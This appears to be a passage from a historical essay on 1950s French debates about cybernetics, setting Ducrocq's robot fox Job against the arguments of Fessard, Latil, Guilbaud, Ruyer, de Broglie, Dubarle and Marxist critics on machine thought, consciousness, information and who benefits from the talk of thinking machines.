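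One phrase in the 1955 book comes closer to naming something the diagram leaves out. Ducrocq wrote that a man puts on the costume of captain, pilot or helmsman "sur son simple désir", just as he wishes. A machine could fill all three posts and still have no wish to go anywhere, so someone else would have to supply the reason for the voyage. Ducrocq may have chosen the phrase only because it came easily, and it would be rash to read much into it, but neither the diagram nor the definition of life accounts for the wish.

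### Awareness

In 1951, Fessard made a distinction that is missing from Ducrocq's article. He proposed defining thought by the operations it can perform, and said that machines "think" in that sense but lack the mental experience of a human brain. Everything Ducrocq hoped to add to Job concerns operations. With more cells and better circuits, a fox could tell more things apart, store more of its past and do more with both. The conclusion that it would also be aware of anything requires a further premise, such as that awareness is nothing more than a sufficiently rich combination of present and stored impressions. A premise of this kind may be true, but a count of neurons does not establish it.

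At the same conference, Fessard suggested another possibility, that the electric fields in certain regions of the brain might have the same structure as a person's perceptions. If so, a machine might perform every operation a brain does and still lack experience, because its valves and relays would not produce the right fields. At a symposium in Montreal in 1953, he moved somewhat closer to the cyberneticians. He again criticised models that relied on rigid wiring, but he also matched elementary features of nervous circuits with what he called elementary operations of consciousness, including integration. Ducrocq's integrative memory might have fitted this scheme, but Ducrocq did not connect it with consciousness.

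Ducrocq's article does not use *conscience*, the French word for consciousness. It comes closest in the passage on interrupted perception, where the brain takes cognisance of the world at intervals, but there he is explaining how the brain collects information. He is more likely to have discussed consciousness in *Logique de la vie* or in the trilogy that began with *Cybernétique et univers*, though no explicit statement on it has been found in any of these books.

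The memoir that compared *L'ère des robots* with Teilhard de Chardin does not show that Ducrocq shared Teilhard's belief that consciousness grows as matter becomes more complex. That belief is very nearly the premise missing from Ducrocq's argument, but the memoir records only one reader's comparison.

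## French critics of the thinking machine

French critics of thinking machines in these years raised different objections. Some denied that machines think, others denied that machines are conscious, and a few suspected that talk of thinking machines served somebody's interest. These claims are independent. Fessard, for example, granted that machines "think" but not that they have experience. And even if a machine were both thinking and conscious, a government could still avoid responsibility for its own policy by presenting it as the machine's advice.

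Pierre de Latil, who described how Ducrocq built Miso, is the only one of these critics known to have written about Ducrocq's robots. De Broglie's *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique* (1952) discussed Grey Walter's tortoises but did not mention Ducrocq. No reference to Ducrocq has been found in the others' work, and several of them wrote before Job existed. The critics therefore did not make the comparison with Job themselves, and the replies drawn here from Ducrocq's texts are ones he could have given but did not.

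### Borrowed words

In *La Pensée artificielle* (1953), Latil wrote that it would be a mistake to attribute attention, memory, judgement or imagination to machines. He called the problem of artificial thought a false one, an anthropomorphism. Johnson explains that by "artificial thought", the phrase in his title, Latil meant human thought that people have handed over to a machine. Latil defined a machine as a recorder of thought. If someone reasons that the heating should come on whenever the room falls below 18 degrees and builds a thermostat to do this, the thermostat applies that person's reasoning but does no reasoning of its own.

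This argument assumes that a person put any reasoning the machine carries out into it, and that words such as "judgement" belong to whoever did the reasoning. Ducrocq used all four of Latil's words except "attention" when he wrote about Job.

Ducrocq's best reply is that he had tied his terms to circuits, as he tied "memory" to the character motor. He could also have disputed the assumption about where the reasoning comes from. He chose the currents at which Job's relay opened and closed and the rule by which the motor moved, but not the position the motor would reach after an afternoon of bumping into furniture. "Judgement" is harder to defend, because Job's relay has no way to misjudge. This supports Latil, who preferred the word *écart* (deviation) to *erreur* because he held that machines do not make errors.

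Latil did think machines mattered to psychology. He expected them to make people question the traditional divisions of the mind, and he thought the study of machines would become the basis of the study of man. Ducrocq questioned one such division when he separated recording from integrative memory. The two men disagreed more about whether to describe machines in human terms than about what machines do.

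In *La Cybernétique* (1954), Guilbaud complained that some accounts confused *servo-mécanismes* with *cerveaux mécaniques*, or mechanical brains. In French, *servo* and *cerveau* sound the same. A servomechanism such as a car's power steering only follows commands, which is a poor reason to call it a brain. Ducrocq instead based his case for Job as a model brain on its memory, which does not count as servo-control by his own strict definition. He was less careful with his titles, one of which was *Appareils et Cerveaux électroniques*.

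Guilbaud also used the word "reflex" differently from Ducrocq. He borrowed the term "reflex machines" from the engineer Jacques Lafitte for machines that adjust to outside conditions through feedback, and he ranked them above looms and pianolas, which run through a fixed programme. For Ducrocq, a reflex was what Job had to surpass. Job's touch circuit is therefore one of its most advanced parts in Guilbaud's terms, but its most primitive in Ducrocq's. According to Johnson, Guilbaud added that machines progress from one class to the other by degrees, as builders make one adjustment control another. This account fits Job well, since its memory shifts the setting of a circuit that already responds to the angle of the head, but it doesn't identify a point at which adjusting becomes thinking.

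### Ruyer on where information comes from

The philosopher Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) asked where the information in a machine comes from. He published an article on the myths and realities of cybernetics in *Les Temps modernes* in 1952, and a critical book, *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information*, in 1954. Gagnon (*Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?*, 2013) explains that Ruyer approached the problem more as a psychologist than as a physicist.

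Engineers measured information with a formula devised by the American mathematician Claude Shannon. The average information in one signal, in bits, is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible signals. Job's main relay has two positions. If it is closed half the time, an observer who checks it at random gains 1 bit. If it is closed nine-tenths of the time, the observer gains only about 0.47 bits on average, because a guess would usually have been right. These figures depend only on the probabilities, so they would be the same if the relay worked a doorbell. Ruyer was interested in meaning, which the formula does not measure.

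A telegram illustrates Ruyer's argument. A woman wires her brother that their aunt will arrive on Tuesday. Machines can turn the letters into pulses, carry the pulses and print the letters again, with no clerk at either end. But the pulses mean nothing until the brother understands them, and they form this particular message because his sister had something to tell him. Ruyer held that communication always runs from one consciousness to another, however many automatic devices lie between them. In a review of the book's English translation, Gagnon sums this up as a refusal of information without an informer. Ruyer also noticed that surprise measures information only at the brother's end, because the message is the obvious thing for his sister to say.

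Communication theory gave Ruyer some support, because a faulty line can lose information but cannot add any. De Broglie imagined telegraphing the proof of a theorem over a line whose errors might make it unintelligible. But if he telegraphed an explanation of why he could not prove the theorem, no error would ever turn it into the proof. If machines only transmit information, that information must have come from somewhere else, and Ruyer traced it back to a conscious being.

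The weak premise in Ruyer's argument is that machines only transmit information. The photoelectric cells of Job, Ducrocq's fox, respond to a lamp that nobody lit to send it a message. The position of Job's character motor at the end of a day depends on that day's events, and Ducrocq could not have worked it out from his circuit diagram. So Job acquires something that Ducrocq did not put in and nobody sent. Ruyer could have answered that the position of a motor, like the rings of a tree, is not information until somebody reads it. This is consistent, but it makes his conclusion true by definition. If information is whatever a conscious being understands, then no unconscious machine can originate any, and no experiment on Job could count for or against the claim.

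Ruyer offered a more concrete argument about damaged messages. A reader can restore a text if its letters are only moderately jumbled. His example was an intelligence-test puzzle in which the reader has to find which of ROFD, TROENCI, CAMIS, GERSIN and IATF is not a make of car. The reader finds Ford, Citroën, Simca and Fiat, and is left with Singer, the sewing machine. But the reader does this by drawing on names already in memory, and a machine can do the same. It only has to put the letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that ROFD becomes DFOR, and look for a car maker whose name gives the same result. The puzzle therefore shows that restoring a message requires stored knowledge, but not that it requires consciousness.

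Ruyer's account of responses is more damaging to Ducrocq. According to Petitpierre (2023), Ruyer distinguished thematic from automatic responses and used the distinction to show the limits of the cybernetic analogy. An automatic response follows from its trigger, while a thematic response follows from what the situation is about and can take quite different forms. A person who smells smoke, for example, may shout, telephone or open a window. Job's relay responds automatically. It registers only the total current, so a sound and a turn of the head have the same effect if they lower the current by the same amount. What Ducrocq called judgement therefore combines impressions by discarding the information about what each was an impression of.

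Ruyer had a similar objection to mechanical memory. According to Gagnon, he complained that cybernetics reduces memory to configurations stored in space, whereas a real memory has to anticipate as well as retain. Gagnon illustrates this with the American psychologist Karl Lashley's work on how people order their words. An English speaker says "an" in "an old house" because they are already anticipating the word "old". The position of the character motor in Job, Ducrocq's fox, is a stored configuration and contains nothing about what will happen next. Ducrocq's ship diagram is less open to this objection, because its pilot plans ahead and Ducrocq expected machines to take over the pilot's post.

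Ruyer held that learning meant setting up a new feedback circuit. Ducrocq's fox, Job, could not do this. After a year of wandering, it would still have had only the circuits that Ducrocq had wired.

Ruyer put consciousness at the beginning because he did not believe that it could come from anything else. In a later book, *L'Animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique* (1964), he attacked the "orthodox" view that life arises from chemical combinations and consciousness from currents in the nerves, which he considered a disguised belief in magic. He proposed panpsychism instead, the view that mind in some form runs through all of nature. As La Vie des idées (2021) notes, he also broke with the kind of dualism that sets human beings apart. He would therefore have drawn the line between an amoeba and Ducrocq's electronic fox, not between humans and everything else. An amoeba improvises as it puts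 out a false foot, and Ruyer thought that an organism guides its movements as a whole, whereas the parts of a machine act on one another step by step.

Ducrocq drew no such line, since he called life the natural realisation of cybernetics. The charge of magic would apply to him only if he had claimed that circuits become conscious, and he did not claim this in the article on his animals. If mind runs through all of nature, as panpsychism holds, Ruyer needs to explain why a machine fox made of natural materials lacks it. Saying that organisms are unified and machines are not describes a difference, but does not explain why it should matter to consciousness.

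Some of Ruyer's evidence is out of date. Woodward (2023), his translator, writes in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla* that Ruyer found it hard to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation and chess. Machines now do all three well, which refutes his expectation but leaves open whether they originate information in his sense.

### De Broglie on creation and consciousness

De Broglie granted that calculating machines had logical faculties in a sense, and that Grey Walter's tortoises had conditioned reflexes just like those of living beings. But he did not accept that such machines work the same way human thought does.

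One reason was the lack of creativity that de Broglie had already pointed out at the 1951 conference. Machines calculate faster and more reliably than people because they work automatically, but he thought this also left them with no creative faculty and no desire to go beyond what people already know. He relied on the physicist Léon Brillouin, who had stressed that calculating machines can do only the work people built them to do. Ducrocq's Calliope was a partial answer. He built it to compose texts but did not compose them himself, so a machine can do the work it was built for and still produce results its builder did not foresee. He had no answer on desire, since nothing in his machines corresponds to the wish that, in his account, leads a man to play the captain. De Broglie's doubt that machines could make great scientific discoveries was a prediction about performance, and it has held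 up no better than Ruyer's doubts about chess.

De Broglie's other reason was his view that thought is inconceivable without consciousness of one's own existence and personality, which he held that machines lack. Ducrocq could have accepted that thought requires consciousness without giving up anything he said about Job, because his definition of a cerebral act did not mention awareness. Job could therefore perform cerebral acts in Ducrocq's sense without thinking in de Broglie's.

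De Broglie gave little argument that machines are unconscious. He called it impossible to attribute a consciousness like ours to them, and he compared them with all the other tools people have made since the flint axe. But we can't tell whether something has experience from the fact that people made it for their own use.

Ducrocq and de Broglie disagreed about life. Both associated it with resistance to entropy, but de Broglie did not think that cybernetics could explain it. He argued that cybernetics belonged to classical physics, whereas the stability of atoms, and therefore of genes, depends on quantum physics. He took this point from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, and he agreed with Brillouin that a full explanation of life would need laws that nobody had yet discovered. The quantum argument proves less than he wanted, because transistors also depend on quantum physics, yet an engineer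 can describe a feedback loop built from them without mentioning it. Johnson notes that in 1955 Ducrocq cited the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who had described, before quantum physics existed, how organisms keep their internal conditions steady.

### Who gains from thinking machines

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican priest and logician, raised the political question in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints his article. Dubarle accepted the comparison between machines and brains, matching electrical circuits with neurons, and wrote that machines had something like reflexes, nervous disorders and a psychology. Six years before Ruyer's book, he also thought it possible to build a machine that would play chess better than any average player.

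Dubarle worried about a machine for governing, and proof that machines really think would have given him more reason to. The machine would collect information about markets or public opinion, forecast how people would react and work out the state's best move. Dubarle treated politics as a game in the mathematical sense, but one whose rules change as the players react to the results, so that forecasts soon fail. He thought forecasts could be stable only if most people either remained unaware enough for informed players to exploit them or were willing to leave the game to a few leaders.

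Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, discusses four articles on "Machines à penser" that the review *Esprit* published in September 1950. The review's editor, Albert Béguin, called his article "L'âge des robots", almost the title Ducrocq chose for his book three years later. Béguin warned of an inhuman city out of Kafka, where the only joy would be seeing that everything worked, and attacked technocrats who recognised no law but statistics and measurable efficiency. Dubarle, Guilbaud and the physician Paul Chauchard were calmer. They thought enthusiasts had promised far too much, and Dubarle now wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist.

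Ducrocq would have answered Béguin by pointing to the factory, where he expected automation to free workers from serving as links in a control loop. That addresses the fear of drudgery but not the fear of technocrats, because Ducrocq's ship diagram includes a post for a captain but does not show who appoints him.

André Lentin made the Marxist case in the review *La Pensée* in the spring of 1953. He conceded in his title, "La Cybernétique: problèmes réels et mystification", that some of the problems were real. In Marxist usage, a mystification is a way of talking that hides relations between people. If a factory owner installs automatic controls and dismisses the inspectors, saying that a machine now does the judging draws attention away from the owner, who decided to buy it.

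Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*, likened Lentin's article to a Soviet attack published the same year as Lentin's, "Whom does cybernetics serve?" Lentin cannot have copied it, because his article came out in March or April and the Soviet one in that year's fifth issue of *Voprosy filosofii*. According to Triclot, the French communist press of the 1950s was also extremely hostile to cybernetics, which it regarded as a mystification from the United States. Johnson says this attitude lasted until Soviet policy changed in the mid-1950s, which suggests that it owed more to politics than to any discovery about machines.

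Hostility produced little analysis. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, finds that Marxists developed little criticism of cybernetics, probably because they still saw machines as freeing workers from labour. Ducrocq saw them that way too. A Marxist could have shared his hopes for the automatic factory and still objected to his description of future robots as a people of slaves that would do whatever human beings chose. That description does not distinguish the owner of the robots from the worker they replace.

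This objection cannot settle whether Job remembers or judges, since a claim can suit factory owners and still be true. But it raises a question that Ducrocq and his fellow popularisers seldom asked. Johnson observes that they presented guided missiles and pilotless rockets as facts of the new technology, not as problems. He finds one expression of doubt, by Latil, who remarked that the machines that could make full use of cybernetics seemed usable only for works of death.
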